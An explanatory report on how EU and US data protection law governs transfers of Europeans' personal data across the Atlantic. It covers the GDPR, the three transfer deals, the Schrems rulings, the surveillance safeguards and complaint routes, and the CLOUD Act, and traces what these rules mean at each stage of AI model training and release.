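# US and EU efforts to align data protection regimes and their consequences for global AI development

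## How personal data crosses the Atlantic and enters AI training

The European Union allows personal data to leave its territory only if it remains legally protected. The United States, home to many of the companies that store and analyse Europeans' data, has no general federal privacy law. Since 2000 the two sides have agreed on three successive arrangements for transferring data from Europe to American companies, and the EU's highest court annulled the first two. These rules now also affect artificial intelligence, because developers train language models on vast collections of text, much of it about people.

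The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) defines personal data broadly, as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A name, a location or an online identifier can be enough to make someone identifiable, even if only indirectly. A forum post under a nickname may therefore qualify, and so may a web page that anyone can read, because the definition makes no exception for information that is already public.

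### Two ways of protecting privacy

The GDPR, in force since 2018, is a single law that covers almost every kind of organisation, from hospitals to advertising networks to AI laboratories. Its first article treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, and a company therefore needs a legal ground to process such data. "Processing" covers every operation from collection and storage to dissemination and erasure. Of the six legal grounds, which include consent, the performance of a contract and legal obligation, legitimate interest matters most for AI, because asking millions of strangers for consent to use their writing is impractical. It allows a company to process data without consent unless the interests or rights of the people concerned outweigh its own.

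Even with a legal ground for using personal data, the company must collect it for specified purposes, avoid later uses incompatible with those purposes, and take no more than it needs. It may not use data about health, religion, political opinions or a few other subjects unless a listed exception applies.

Each EU member state must have at least one independent public authority to supervise compliance with the GDPR. The campaign group noyb, in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, traces that requirement to the EU treaties, which member states can change only by unanimous vote. The GDPR also covers a company with no office in the EU if it offers goods or services to people there, even free of charge, or monitors their behaviour there. An American chatbot company that seeks users in Spain is therefore directly subject to the GDPR, whatever route its data take.

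Congress has passed no equivalent and has instead legislated by sector. *Preemption and Privacy Law* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) lists the main laws. Health care providers and insurers need a patient's consent, with exceptions, before they disclose medical information. Banks must let customers opt out before sharing their details with outsiders. Websites for children need a parent's permission to collect data from anyone under 13. Other statutes cover credit reports and telephone, cable and satellite companies. Most of these laws let states add stricter protections. California and Vermont, for instance, require banks to get customers' consent before sharing their details, rather than just letting them opt out.

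States have also begun to pass general privacy laws, starting with California in 2018. The law blog Byte Back (2026) counted 24 states with such a law by June 2026, up from 20 at the start of the year. The four newest laws take effect between January 2027 and January 2028, according to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026). State laws typically let consumers see, correct and delete their data, and opt out of its sale or its use for targeted advertising. Under a typical state law, an American company can generally use personal data until the consumer objects, whereas a European company must have a legal ground before it begins.

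The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency for consumer protection and competition, is the main national constraint on how companies handle data that the federal sector laws do not cover. Its power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices but does not mention privacy. Solove and Hartzog (2016) date the FTC's enforcement of companies' own privacy policies to the late 1990s. It treats a company that promises to guard its customers' data and then fails to do so as having deceived them. Companies that promise little are harder to accuse of deception, but the FTC can also act on unfair practices, and its *Privacy and Security Enforcement* page includes substantial injury to consumers among the reasons for its lawsuits.

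How closely the FTC resembles a European data protection authority is now in question. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court upheld the president's removal of an FTC commissioner without cause in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Duball (2026) reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that officials on both sides of the Atlantic maintain that the ruling leaves the framework intact. noyb argues that the framework's whole structure has collapsed.

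### The rules for sending data abroad

The European transfer rules apply when personal data leaves the European Economic Area (EEA), made up of the 27 EU member states plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Every other country is a "third country". The GDPR doesn't define "transfer", but the term usually means sending or disclosing personal data from an organisation subject to the GDPR to another organisation in a third country. The same conditions also apply to onward transfers, in which the first foreign recipient passes the data to someone else. An organisation that wants to export data must consider the available routes in a fixed order.

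An organisation sending personal data out of the EU looks first for an adequacy decision, a ruling by the European Commission, the EU's executive, that a third country protects personal data well enough to receive it without further safeguards. *Transfers of Personal Data to Third Countries or International Organisations*, by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, sets out the procedure. The European Commission proposes the decision, the European Data Protection Board (which brings together the national authorities) gives an opinion, and representatives of the member states approve it. The law then treats a transfer to that country like a movement of data inside the EU. A decision may cover a whole country, a territory or a single sector. The European Commission must review it at least every four years, and must suspend, amend or repeal it, as far as necessary, if protection falls short.

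The standard for adequacy is "essential equivalence". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision EU 2023/1795* (2023), the current ruling on the United States, explains the test as the EU Court of Justice has developed it. A country may protect data by quite different means from the EU's, provided that they work in practice and that the system as a whole delivers the required level of protection. The Commission must examine both the rules that bind the companies receiving the data and the limits on what the foreign state may do with it, including whether Europeans have an effective legal remedy against that state. A country can therefore have a good consumer privacy law and still fail the test because of its intelligence agencies' access to data. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Geopolitical fragmentation, the AI race, and global data flows*, considers the standard difficult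 for many non-EU countries to meet.

Without an adequacy decision, the exporter must provide the safeguards itself. The most familiar are standard contractual clauses, terms approved by the Commission in which the recipient promises European-style protection. A multinational group may instead adopt binding corporate rules for data moving between its own companies, once an authority has approved them. A contract binds only the companies that sign it, not the destination country's government. The GDPR allows transfers under these safeguards only where people have enforceable rights and effective remedies, so the exporter must assess the risks, including whether local law would force the recipient to break its commitments.

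Finally, the law allows transfers under a few narrow exceptions. A person may explicitly consent to a transfer after being warned of the risks. A travel agent may send a guest's name to a hotel overseas because the booking requires it. Other exceptions cover legal claims, important public interests and medical emergencies. If none of these applies, an exporter may rely on a compelling legitimate interest, but the transfer must not be repetitive, it may concern only a limited number of people, and the exporter must inform both the authority and the people themselves. A training dataset drawn from millions of web pages does not qualify, because it includes data about too many people.

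### Three deals since 2000

The EU's adequacy decision under each of the three deals has covered only American companies that sign up to a list of privacy principles, not the United States as a whole.

| Arrangement | Start | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | 2000 | Annulled on 6 October 2015 |
| Privacy Shield | 2016 | Annulled on 16 July 2020 |
| Data Privacy Framework | 10 July 2023 | In force |

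Both annulments are named after Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer and founder of noyb who brought the first case, and American surveillance was the central issue in both. During the gap after the second, which lasted six days short of three years, exporters had to rely on contracts and the other safeguards. The Data Privacy Framework (DPF) had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026, according to US Department of Commerce figures in Duball's report. An appeal against the framework by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, was then before the Court of Justice.

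The DPF joins the two legal models by having a company publicly commit to principles close to the GDPR's and letting the FTC take action against it for breaking that commitment. Certification gives the company the right to receive European data. However, the European Commission's decision expressly leaves the GDPR in force for any American company directly subject to it, so a certified developer may import a European dataset lawfully and still lack a legal ground for training a model on it.

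### From a web page to a model

Suppose a woman writes on a French gardening forum under her own name, mentions her town, and adds that her husband has Parkinson's disease. The post contains personal data about two people, some of it about health. One of the exceptions for sensitive data covers information that the person it describes has "manifestly" made public. This might cover the woman's own illnesses if she had described them, but it is much harder to apply to her husband's because he published nothing.

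The post may first leave Europe when it is collected. Developers gather text with crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and copy what they find. If an American company runs its crawler from servers in Virginia, the post crosses the Atlantic when it is copied. Whether the law counts this as a transfer is disputed, because no European organisation chose to send the post to that company. The law is clearer if the forum's owner sells its archive to the developer. The transfer rules then apply, because an organisation subject to the GDPR has disclosed personal data to another organisation in a third country.

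The developer next removes duplicates and junk and stores what remains, often as copies in several data centres. A European laboratory that stores its collection with a cloud company in the United States is making a transfer. The European Data Protection Board also treats access from a third country as a transfer, according to Recording Law's online guide *GDPR International Data Transfers* (2026), whose examples include a system administrator who logs in from outside the EEA. If that reading is right, an outside contractor in Texas who opens a dataset on a server in Dublin can cause a transfer even if the files stay there.

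In training, software cuts the text into short fragments called tokens and has the model repeatedly predict which token comes next. After each batch of predictions, the software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's output. If the data and the processors are already in the same country, the data crosses no further border, but a European developer that rents computing power overseas has to send the data there.

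The result is a file of numbers in which nobody could look up the gardening post. But models memorise some passages, especially those that appear many times in the training text, and can reproduce them. Lawyers disagree about when a model itself contains personal data, and at least one regulator has acted on the view that it can. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a case in which South Korea's privacy authority ordered Alipay, a Chinese payments company, to destroy AI models containing personal information that had been sent to China in breach of Korean law. The order does not bind European authorities, but it shows that a developer can be forced to destroy a model built on unlawfully transferred data.

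Most developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Conversations with users are a valuable source of these examples. When someone in Madrid talks to an American chatbot, the conversation may go first to the company's European subsidiary and then to the parent in California. The DPF covers this transfer between the two organisations if the parent has certified. If the parent passes transcripts to a firm in another country whose staff grade the answers, it makes an onward transfer.

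Fine-tuning on users' prompts also changes the purpose of the data, since users typed them to get an answer, not to improve a product. Under the GDPR, the company must assess whether the new use is compatible with the original one, considering the link between the two purposes, the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for the person. The DPF principles likewise forbid incompatible uses. If a use is compatible but materially different, the company must first give people a clear opportunity to opt out.

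After training a model, the developer decides how to release it. The developer may keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send in questions, so that only questions and answers travel. Or it may publish the weights for anyone to download. If the weights contain personal data, publishing them makes that data available in every country at once, to recipients whom the developer cannot identify and with whom it has signed no data transfer contract. The transfer rules depend on the exporter knowing where the data is going, so they are hard to apply to a public download.

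### What "alignment" can mean

People who talk about aligning US and EU data protection law may mean any of three different projects. No one has proposed a single treaty to merge the two legal systems.

The EU-US Data Privacy Framework (DPF) is the current deal for transferring personal data from the EU to the US. It leaves each side's laws in place and sets conditions on the data transferred. An American customer of a certified company gains no rights under the DPF, because it protects only data received from Europe. The US government had to change some of its own practices to obtain the deal. In October 2022, President Biden issued an executive order on safeguards in signals intelligence, and the attorney general set up a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints.

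Another is convergence, in which the laws themselves become more alike. On the American side, the most likely means is the SECURE Data Act, a bill that House Republicans introduced in April 2026. It would replace the state privacy laws with a single federal law, largely following the model most of those states already share, according to the law firm Hunton's *House Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill SECURE Data Act* (2026). A general federal law would remove one of the clearest differences between the two systems. American law would still differ from European law, and the bill's supporters promote it as an American alternative to Europe's rules, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). In late August 2026, the tracking service LegiScan still listed the bill as pending in committee on its page for the *SECURE Data Act*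 (2026). Europe can also move towards America. The Digital Omnibus, a package that the Commission proposed in November 2025, would simplify parts of the GDPR, including its treatment of AI.

Governments can also promise in a trade agreement not to block data flows between them and not to require data localisation, the storage or processing of data inside the country. The United States, Mexico and Canada made such promises in the agreement that took effect in 2020. These trade commitments limit what governments can do, whereas an adequacy decision is a judgment about whether a destination is safe. The DPF gives the United States no comparable guarantee, because the Commission can still suspend or repeal the adequacy decision behind it.

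After the 2020 Schrems II judgment, the Commission negotiated with the US government, and the talks led to a set of American measures and a Commission decision. The process excludes other countries by design, because an adequacy decision concerns a single destination, but the terms can still affect them. When a certified American company sends European conversations to a contractor in Manila for grading, the Data Privacy Framework's rules on onward transfer still apply, and the contractor has to work under conditions that the Philippine government had no part in writing.

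## The case for a negotiated transfer framework

The European Commission and the US Department of Commerce argue that Europeans' data can be safe in the United States without either side rewriting its law. In the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), the department describes partners who share a commitment to privacy but "take different approaches" to it, and presents the Data Privacy Framework (DPF) as a reliable way to move data between them. The framework depends on promises from companies about how they handle data and from the US government about surveillance.

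Large companies have good reason to like this arrangement. Microsoft has joined the court case over the framework on the Commission's side, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft поможет Еврокомиссии отстоять механизм передачи данных из ЕС в США* (2026). The company believes the outcome will determine whether its many corporate customers can keep using the framework.

The best argument for negotiating with the US government is that a contract between companies can't bind the National Security Agency (NSA). The European Commission had leverage because thousands of American companies wanted an adequacy decision, which it could grant or withhold.

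### What a company promises

Joining the DPF is voluntary, and only organisations under the authority of the FTC or the US Department of Transportation are eligible. Under the European Commission's 2023 decision, an applicant tells the Commerce Department what personal data it will receive and for what purposes, how it will verify its own compliance, and which independent body will hear complaints. It must also publish a privacy policy that commits it to the framework's principles. Officials check the application, including whether the policy links to the right complaint form, and then add the company to a public list. From that day, European organisations may send it data under the framework.

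The company must renew its self-certification every year. It may verify its compliance through an internal review instead of hiring an outside auditor. The department also spot-checks randomly chosen companies to see whether someone answers complaints, whether the privacy policy is available and still meets the requirements, and whether the chosen complaints body is accessible. These checks are more likely to catch an unavailable privacy policy than misuse of data.

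Under the principles, a company must tell people what data it holds and why, and must secure that data. It can keep the data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires, with exceptions for research and a few other uses. People can see their data, have errors corrected, and have data deleted if the company processed it in breach of the principles. The company generally needs express consent before using sensitive information, such as health data, for a new purpose or disclosing it to someone else.

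Some of what AI companies do fits this scheme badly. The principles contain no specific rule on fully automated decisions. The Commission reasoned that the European organisation that collected the data would typically make such decisions and would then be subject to the GDPR. It cited a 2018 study that found no evidence that American recipients were normally making them, but the study is much older than today's AI products. The framework also excludes personal data in journalistic material and media archives, so a European newspaper that licenses its archive to an American AI developer needs another legal route to transfer the personal data in it.

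The onward transfer rule is stricter. A certified company may pass data to another organisation, in the United States or elsewhere, only for limited and specified purposes and under a contract that requires the same level of protection as the principles. Companies in the same corporate group may use a comparable arrangement. If an American chatbot company's grading firm in Manila hires a subcontractor, that subcontractor must protect the data to the same standard. A grading firm that can no longer meet its obligations must notify the American company. The American company is in principle liable for damage along the chain unless it proves that it was not responsible for the event that caused it.

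A company that withdraws from the framework must delete or return the data, or keep protecting it. If it keeps the data, it must either confirm every year that it still applies the principles or use another authorised safeguard, such as a contract. A company that the department removes for persistent violations must return or delete the data.

### How a complaint against a company works

Someone who thinks a certified company has broken its promises has several places to turn.

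| Where the complaint goes | What can happen there |
|---|---|
| The company | It must respond within 45 days |
| The independent body that the company chose | It investigates free of charge and can require the company to correct the problem or delete data |
| A European data protection authority | It can advise on a remedy if the company has accepted its oversight, or refer the complaint to the American authorities |
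| The Commerce Department | It tries to resolve the complaint and can remove a persistent offender from the list |
| The FTC | It can investigate and seek binding orders, then civil penalties if the company disobeys them |
| An arbitration panel | It can make a binding decision, but cannot award money |

People can use these routes in any order, but must try certain others before arbitration. The participant search page on the Commerce Department's Privacy Shield website lists European authorities and private American organisations such as JAMS and TRUSTe as independent bodies. A company that transfers its employees' data under the framework must accept the European authorities' oversight for that data.

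Arbitration takes place in the United States, but complainants can take part by video at no cost, and their national authority can help them prepare the claim. They pay for any lawyer they hire. An American court can enforce the result. Anyone who wants compensation has to sue separately, for example under a state's consumer protection law.

At the conference Duball covered in November 2026, Alex Greenstein, who directs the programme at the Commerce Department, responded to worries about the FTC's independence from the president. He said a company would have to commit fairly serious wrongdoing, and leave complaints unresolved at every earlier step, before a case reached the FTC. That makes the FTC less important to everyday complaints, but it also means those complaints depend heavily on bodies the companies chose.

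The FTC brought around 22 cases under Privacy Shield, the previous arrangement. Some concerned companies that falsely claimed to be members, and others concerned breaches of specific requirements, such as failing to verify compliance. The low number could mean that most companies kept their promises or that regulators rarely discovered violations. In its decision, the Commission counts this record as evidence of enforcement but doesn't establish which explanation is right.

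### Limits on American surveillance

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant, and American service providers must help. A special court reviews the categories of intelligence and the procedures every year. NSA analysts then select individual targets, using identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers.

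The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14086* (2022) added limits to US electronic spying (signals intelligence). Agencies may collect information only when they reasonably assess that doing so is necessary to advance an approved intelligence priority. They must also keep the collection proportionate by weighing the importance of the priority against the effect on people's privacy, whatever their nationality, and must consider less intrusive sources first.

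The order permits spying for 12 objectives, from protecting against terrorism to understanding a foreign government's intentions. It prohibits spying to suppress dissent, to disadvantage people because of their religion or ethnicity, or to give American companies a commercial advantage. An agency may therefore be allowed to read a European diplomat's emails, but it cannot read a European activist's emails in order to silence criticism of the United States.

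The Commission concluded that these rules limit surveillance to what is strictly necessary, as EU law requires. But the order's standard of necessity is looser than that phrase suggests. Signals intelligence does not have to be the only available means of obtaining the information, and agencies may use it to confirm what they already know from another source. The president can also add surveillance objectives and keep them secret if publishing them would endanger national security.

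The order allows agencies to collect data in bulk, without selecting specific people or accounts, only when targeted collection can't reasonably obtain the necessary information. According to the Commission, agencies may do this only outside the United States. That still leaves some risk that they will intercept European data on its way across the Atlantic.

### One complaint from Lisbon

Suppose a translator in Lisbon uses an American chatbot to work on documents about Iranian politics, and suspects that US intelligence agencies have read her conversations. She can complain in Portuguese to Portugal's data protection authority. She must explain why she believes there was a violation, how her data reached the United States, what she wants done and what other remedies she has tried. She should name the agencies if she knows them.

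She does not have to prove that anyone spied on her, which helps because people rarely have evidence of secret surveillance. However, the complaint must concern her own data, transferred after the EU's designation under the order took effect in 2023, and she can't bring it on behalf of a campaign group. The Portuguese authority checks her identity and the complaint, then forwards the complaint through the secretariat of the European Data Protection Board.

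The first stage takes place inside the US intelligence community. The Civil Liberties Protection Officer, who works for the Director of National Intelligence, obtains the relevant records and decides whether an agency broke American law. The director may not interfere, and may not remove the officer over this work except for misconduct or similar reasons. The officer must apply the law impartially but also give "appropriate deference" to national security officials' judgments. If the officer finds a violation, the agencies must carry out the remedy, which could mean deleting the translator's conversations or withdrawing intelligence reports based on them. The order does not list money as a remedy.

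The translator eventually receives a reply through the Portuguese authority. She learns that the review "either did not identify any covered violations" or led to a decision requiring "appropriate remediation", but not which. She would get the same reply if nobody had looked at her conversations, if an agency had read them lawfully, or if it had read them unlawfully and then deleted them. The officer writes a decision with reasons, but it is classified.

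The complainant then has 60 days to ask the Data Protection Review Court to review the case. An intelligence agency can also request a review. The attorney general appoints at least six judges from outside the government for renewable four-year terms and can dismiss them only for cause. Three of them hear the case, with access to the classified record.

A special advocate with a security clearance argues for the complainant's interests before the judges. The advocate can send her written questions but can't show her any secret evidence. The complainant may submit her own arguments, but she has to write them without knowing what the officer found or why.

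The judges can rule that there is no evidence that surveillance involved her data, uphold the officer's decision, or replace it with their own. Their ruling binds the agencies and is the final decision on her complaint. She receives essentially the same statement as before, with the court's name in place of the officer's.

Every complainant gets the same reply because a foreign spy could otherwise file a complaint to find out whether the Americans were watching. The Commission accepts this standard reply because it protects secret operations while confirming that someone investigated the complaint. The translator gets an investigation she probably couldn't have obtained in an ordinary court, but she can't judge whether it was a good one.

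The complainant may learn more later. At least every five years, the Commerce Department must ask the agencies whether they have declassified information about the review of her complaint. If they have, the department must notify her that the information may be available. The first check is due by October 2027.

Outside oversight is also less certain than the Commission implies. The Commission says the complaint system is subject to an annual review by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent US agency, but the order only "encouraged" the board to conduct one. The board's staff did complete a separate review of how the agencies had written the new safeguards into their own policies, published as *Review of Policies and Procedures Implementing Enhanced Safeguards for U.S. Signals Intelligence* (2025).

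### What AI developers use

The framework has more than 3,700 participants, but some of the best-known AI developers appear to rely mainly on standard contractual clauses. The Commerce Department's list is the definitive record of who is certified. Privacy notices are also useful evidence, because certified companies must tell people that they participate.

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) contains no such statement. The company's Irish subsidiary is responsible for European users' data, which OpenAI stores and processes in the United States and elsewhere. OpenAI relies on adequacy decisions where they exist and on contractual clauses elsewhere. The United States as a whole has no adequacy decision, so European users' conversations probably reach the American parent under the clauses.

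For business customers, Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) includes the standard clauses wherever the law requires them, with the European customer as exporter and Anthropic as importer. Anthropic also promises to provide information that customers need for a transfer impact assessment, the exporter's check on the destination country's law. OpenAI's business terms also use the clauses, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Data Processing Addendum*, which notes that the actual level of protection depends partly on that assessment.

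Neither company explains the choice in these documents. One plausible reason is that clauses can cover transfers to many countries, whereas DPF certification covers only those to the United States. Clauses would also remain in place if a court annulled the framework.

### How much the framework saves

Defenders' main practical argument is that without a framework, every exporter would have to assess American surveillance law for itself. A multinational can pay for that, but a ten-person software company in Tallinn probably can't. Under a framework, the company only has to check that its American supplier is on the list of certified companies and that the certification covers the data it wants to send. The Commission's decision also binds national data protection authorities, so an authority that considers it unlawful must go to court. An exporter that relies on a contract instead risks an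 authority disagreeing with its assessment.

Without a negotiated framework, companies that transfer data must do substantial legal work themselves. OpenAI's job advertisement *Privacy Enterprise Counsel* seeks a lawyer whose duties include maintaining contractual clauses, agreements between the group's companies and transfer impact assessments. Few small companies could hire someone for that work.

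But comparing certification with no framework at all exaggerates what certification itself saves. The surveillance limits in Executive Order 14086 and the right to complain apply to data from the EU whichever legal tool an exporter uses. *EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, concludes that the changes to American intelligence rules cleared the way for transfers under every GDPR mechanism. If the Tallinn company uses contractual clauses, it still has to complete an assessment, but it can therefore draw on the Commission's analysis of American law. A supplier such as Anthropic can also give the same information to thousands of customers.

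Certification has its own costs. The Federal Register notice estimates 40 minutes of paperwork per response, which doesn't include the work of bringing a company's practices into line with the principles. Participants must also provide a complaints service and contribute to an arbitration fund. The notice doesn't estimate what companies would spend without the framework, so it can't show how much certification saves them.

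If the framework ended, the effect on small companies would depend on the reason. If it ended because of doubts about the FTC, exporters could switch to contractual clauses and still rely on the surveillance safeguards. Louisa Klingvall, the Commission official responsible for data flows, stressed in Duball's report that the dispute over the agency doesn't affect other transfer tools. If a court instead found the surveillance safeguards inadequate, every exporter using clauses would have to reconsider its transfers without the Commission's favourable assessment, and small companies would face the burden that the framework's defenders describe.

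## The case for keeping European data out of American reach

Max Schrems and his organisation noyb argue that the EU cannot lawfully treat the United States as a safe destination for personal data while American law gives Europeans too little protection from the US government. French officials, European cloud companies and many members of the European Parliament also want to keep more data away from American companies, but their main concern is dependence on foreign suppliers. If Congress passed a law that put strong limits on surveillance, with oversight by independent judges, Schrems might have no case left, but a French ministry would still worry that the US government could order its cloud provider to cut off its service.

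### The argument from fundamental rights

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has the same legal force as the EU treaties, so the Court of Justice can annul a Commission decision that conflicts with it. The argument in noyb's June 2026 call for the Commission to withdraw the American adequacy decision has roughly these steps:

1. The Charter gives people a right to private life (Article 7), to protection of their personal data (Article 8) and to an effective remedy before an independent tribunal (Article 47).
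2. Article 8(3) of the Charter requires an independent authority to oversee data protection, as does Article 16(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.
3. A third country must offer essentially equivalent protection. It therefore needs independent oversight of companies and an independent remedy against its intelligence agencies.
4. A body is not independent of a president who can dismiss its members or rewrite its rules.
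5. The United States relies on such bodies for both tasks.

If all five are true, the Commission can't lawfully find American protection adequate, however well the officials involved behave.

The Charter's text settles the first two steps. The third is more open to dispute, because essential equivalence allows a country to protect data by different means. The Commission could argue that agencies, private complaints bodies and courts together perform the role of a European data protection authority. noyb answers that independence is part of the right itself, not just one way of protecting it. That answer is more convincing for surveillance than for commercial oversight. The Court of Justice has explicitly required an independent remedy for surveillance, but neither of its rulings on American transfers depended on the status of the FTC.

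For the fifth step, noyb points to *Trump v. Slaughter* and counts 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision. That count doesn't identify which of the Commission's findings depend on the agency. The Data Protection Review Court has a different weakness. It sits within the executive branch, and its independence rests on President Biden's executive order, which a later president can change without Congress. Its judges are protected from arbitrary dismissal, and the Commission could suspend the framework if a president removed that protection. But a European with a pending complaint would already have lost her independent tribunal. If a statute guaranteed the court's independence, repealing it would require a public vote in both houses of Congress.

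### Schrems I: a finding the Commission never made

In June 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA, Schrems asked Ireland's data protection commissioner to stop Facebook's Irish subsidiary from sending his data to the United States. The commissioner declined to investigate the complaint, partly because the European Commission had accepted Safe Harbor as adequate. Schrems went to the Irish High Court, which asked the Court of Justice whether the Commission's decision prevented an investigation.

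In October 2015, the Court of Justice ruled that a Commission decision approving data transfers to a country does not prevent a national authority from examining a complaint about those transfers. The authority must examine the complaint with complete independence. Only the Court of Justice can annul a Commission decision, but an authority that doubts a decision's validity must be able to bring the matter before a national court, which can then refer it to the Court of Justice.

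The judges then examined Safe Harbor. They read "adequate" protection to mean essentially equivalent protection, which is the origin of the current test. Safe Harbor bound the companies that joined it but not the American government, and it let national security and law enforcement requirements override the companies' promises. The Commission had made no finding about what limited such interference or what legal remedy Europeans had against it.

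The Charter lets governments restrict rights when necessary and proportionate, but they must respect the "essence" of each right. The Court held that a law giving authorities generalised access to the content of people's communications violates the essence of the right to private life. A law that leaves people no legal means to see, correct or erase data about them violates the essence of the right to a remedy.

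The Court annulled Safe Harbor because the Commission had never properly established that American protection was adequate. It did not fully review American surveillance law, so the Commission could in principle try again with better evidence, which it attempted with Privacy Shield.

### Schrems II: surveillance, remedies and contracts

Facebook also used standard contractual clauses, so Schrems rewrote his complaint to challenge transfers made under them. The Irish commissioner went to court over whether the clauses were valid, and the case grew to include Privacy Shield.

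The American government argued that national security lay outside EU data protection law. In July 2020, the Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR applies whenever one company transfers data to another for commercial purposes, even if a foreign intelligence agency might later obtain it.

This time the Court did examine the American rules. It found that Section 702 set no clear limits on surveillance programmes aimed at foreigners abroad. A presidential directive of 2014 imposed some restrictions, but Europeans could not enforce them in court. Executive Order 12333, under which the NSA could collect data travelling through undersea cables, gave them no enforceable rights either. The Court concluded that American surveillance was not limited to what was strictly necessary.

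Privacy Shield created an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle Europeans' complaints. The Court found that this official reported to the secretary of state, had no particular protection from dismissal and could not bind the intelligence agencies. The safeguards in the 2022 executive order respond to each of these defects, but noyb disputes whether an executive order is a solid enough basis for them.

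The Court upheld the contractual clauses, even though a contract can't bind the NSA. The Commission had assessed American law when it approved Privacy Shield, but not when it approved the clauses. Companies use the same clauses for transfers to Brazil, India and dozens of other countries, and in some of them the clauses are enough to protect the data. The clauses were valid because they included a workable way to stop a transfer when they were not enough. The exporter and the recipient must check the destination's law before the transfer. A recipient that can't comply must tell the exporter, which must suspend the transfer or end the contract. If the exporter continues anyway, the data protection authority must step in.

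An exporter can also add its own protections. In its 2021 recommendations, the European Data Protection Board accepted strong encryption as one such measure if the keys stay in Europe. But it could find no effective technical measure for cases where a cloud provider needs to read the data and local law gives the authorities excessive access to it. AI work usually falls into that category, since a model can't ordinarily learn from text that the computer running it can't decrypt.

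Ireland's Data Protection Commission enforced these conditions in May 2023, when it fined Meta, Facebook's parent company, €1.2 billion for transfers under the clauses and ordered it to suspend them. The Data Privacy Framework took effect before the suspension deadline and gave Meta another legal basis for the transfers. Schrems is now preparing a further case, and *Datentransfers in die USA* (Rath, 2026) advises European companies to start thinking about alternatives to American clouds.

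### Europe's own intelligence agencies

American officials have long complained of a double standard. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the GDPR doesn't cover activities outside the scope of EU law. When a French or German agency intercepts a cable with its own equipment, the Court of Justice therefore can't apply the standard it applied to the NSA.

The gap is narrower than this suggests. In October 2020, in a case brought by the French group La Quadrature du Net, the Court ruled that EU law applies when a government makes telecom companies store or hand over customers' data. Governments can order indiscriminate storage of traffic and location data for national security only when they face a serious threat, for a limited time and subject to independent review. Direct interception remains subject to national constitutions and the European Convention on Human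 Rights. The European Court of Human Rights accepts bulk interception in principle, but in 2021 it found British and Swedish safeguards insufficient. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2020 that the country's foreign intelligence service must respect the privacy of communications even when it spies on foreigners abroad.

Europeans can challenge their own governments in independent courts, and sometimes win, but those courts don't always demand as much as the Court of Justice demanded of the United States. This is a good argument for stricter rules in Europe but a weaker defence of American surveillance, because a person's right to a remedy against the NSA doesn't depend on how well French agencies behave. It also undermines the idea that data is safe from spies because it is in Paris. Moving data out of the United States may even expose it to more spies, because Section 702 is aimed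 at foreigners outside the country and the NSA can collect data overseas under looser rules.

### Dependence on American suppliers

European cloud providers' share of the EU market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, according to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Three non-EU companies hold more than 70% of the market. The Commission defends the Data Privacy Framework in court, but writes in the same proposal that the framework "does not remove sovereignty concerns about dependence on third-country providers".

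Those concerns include continuity of service as well as secrecy. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, had lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped providing services to the court itself. Even on Microsoft's account, European governments saw that American sanctions could affect an institution on their own territory in a way that no privacy law would have prevented.

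In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, the head of legal affairs at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that the company would never give French citizens' data to American authorities without France's consent. Carniaux said under oath that he could not, but added that it had never happened. French advocates of sovereignty often quote the first half of that answer, but the second half suggests that the danger is more potential than actual.

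The European Parliament called for less dependence on foreign technology in a January 2026 resolution steered by the French member Sarah Knafo. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on European technological sovereignty* (2026) describes the resolution as a strong call for an industrial policy covering the whole digital economy. European suppliers would benefit from such a policy. Connect Europe (2026), which represents large telecom companies, welcomes common sovereignty rules and asks for public purchasing that creates "real market opportunities for European providers". Its commercial interest doesn't invalidate the security argument, but it is a reason to examine which restrictions security requires.

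### How a CLOUD Act order works

Suppose a federal prosecutor in Ohio is investigating bribery and wants the emails of an engineer in Lyon. The engineer's employer uses an American cloud provider, which keeps the emails in Frankfurt.

A US prosecutor seeking emails stored in Frankfurt asks a judge for a warrant and must show probable cause to believe that the account contains evidence of a crime. The CLOUD Act of 2018 then requires the provider to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the server is in Ohio or Germany. A judge can forbid the provider to tell its customer about the warrant. For some basic records, such as a subscriber's name and address, the prosecutor needs only a subpoena.

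The provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow the order. The Act includes a procedure for conflicts with foreign law, but only for countries that have a data-access agreement with the United States. The United Kingdom and Australia were the first to sign one, and the EU began negotiating its own in 2019. Without an agreement, the provider has to rely on the judge's general power to take foreign law into account. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court order is not enforceable in the EU by itself unless it rests on an international agreement. The provider may therefore have to choose between disobeying an American judge and breaking European law.

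This power is much narrower than Section 702, covering specific accounts in specific investigations, usually with a judge's approval. It also doesn't oblige a provider to decrypt data, so a customer that holds the only key can limit what the prosecutor learns. But storing data in Europe offers little protection by itself. European ownership isn't a complete defence either, because a French cloud company with a substantial business in the United States may fall under American jurisdiction.

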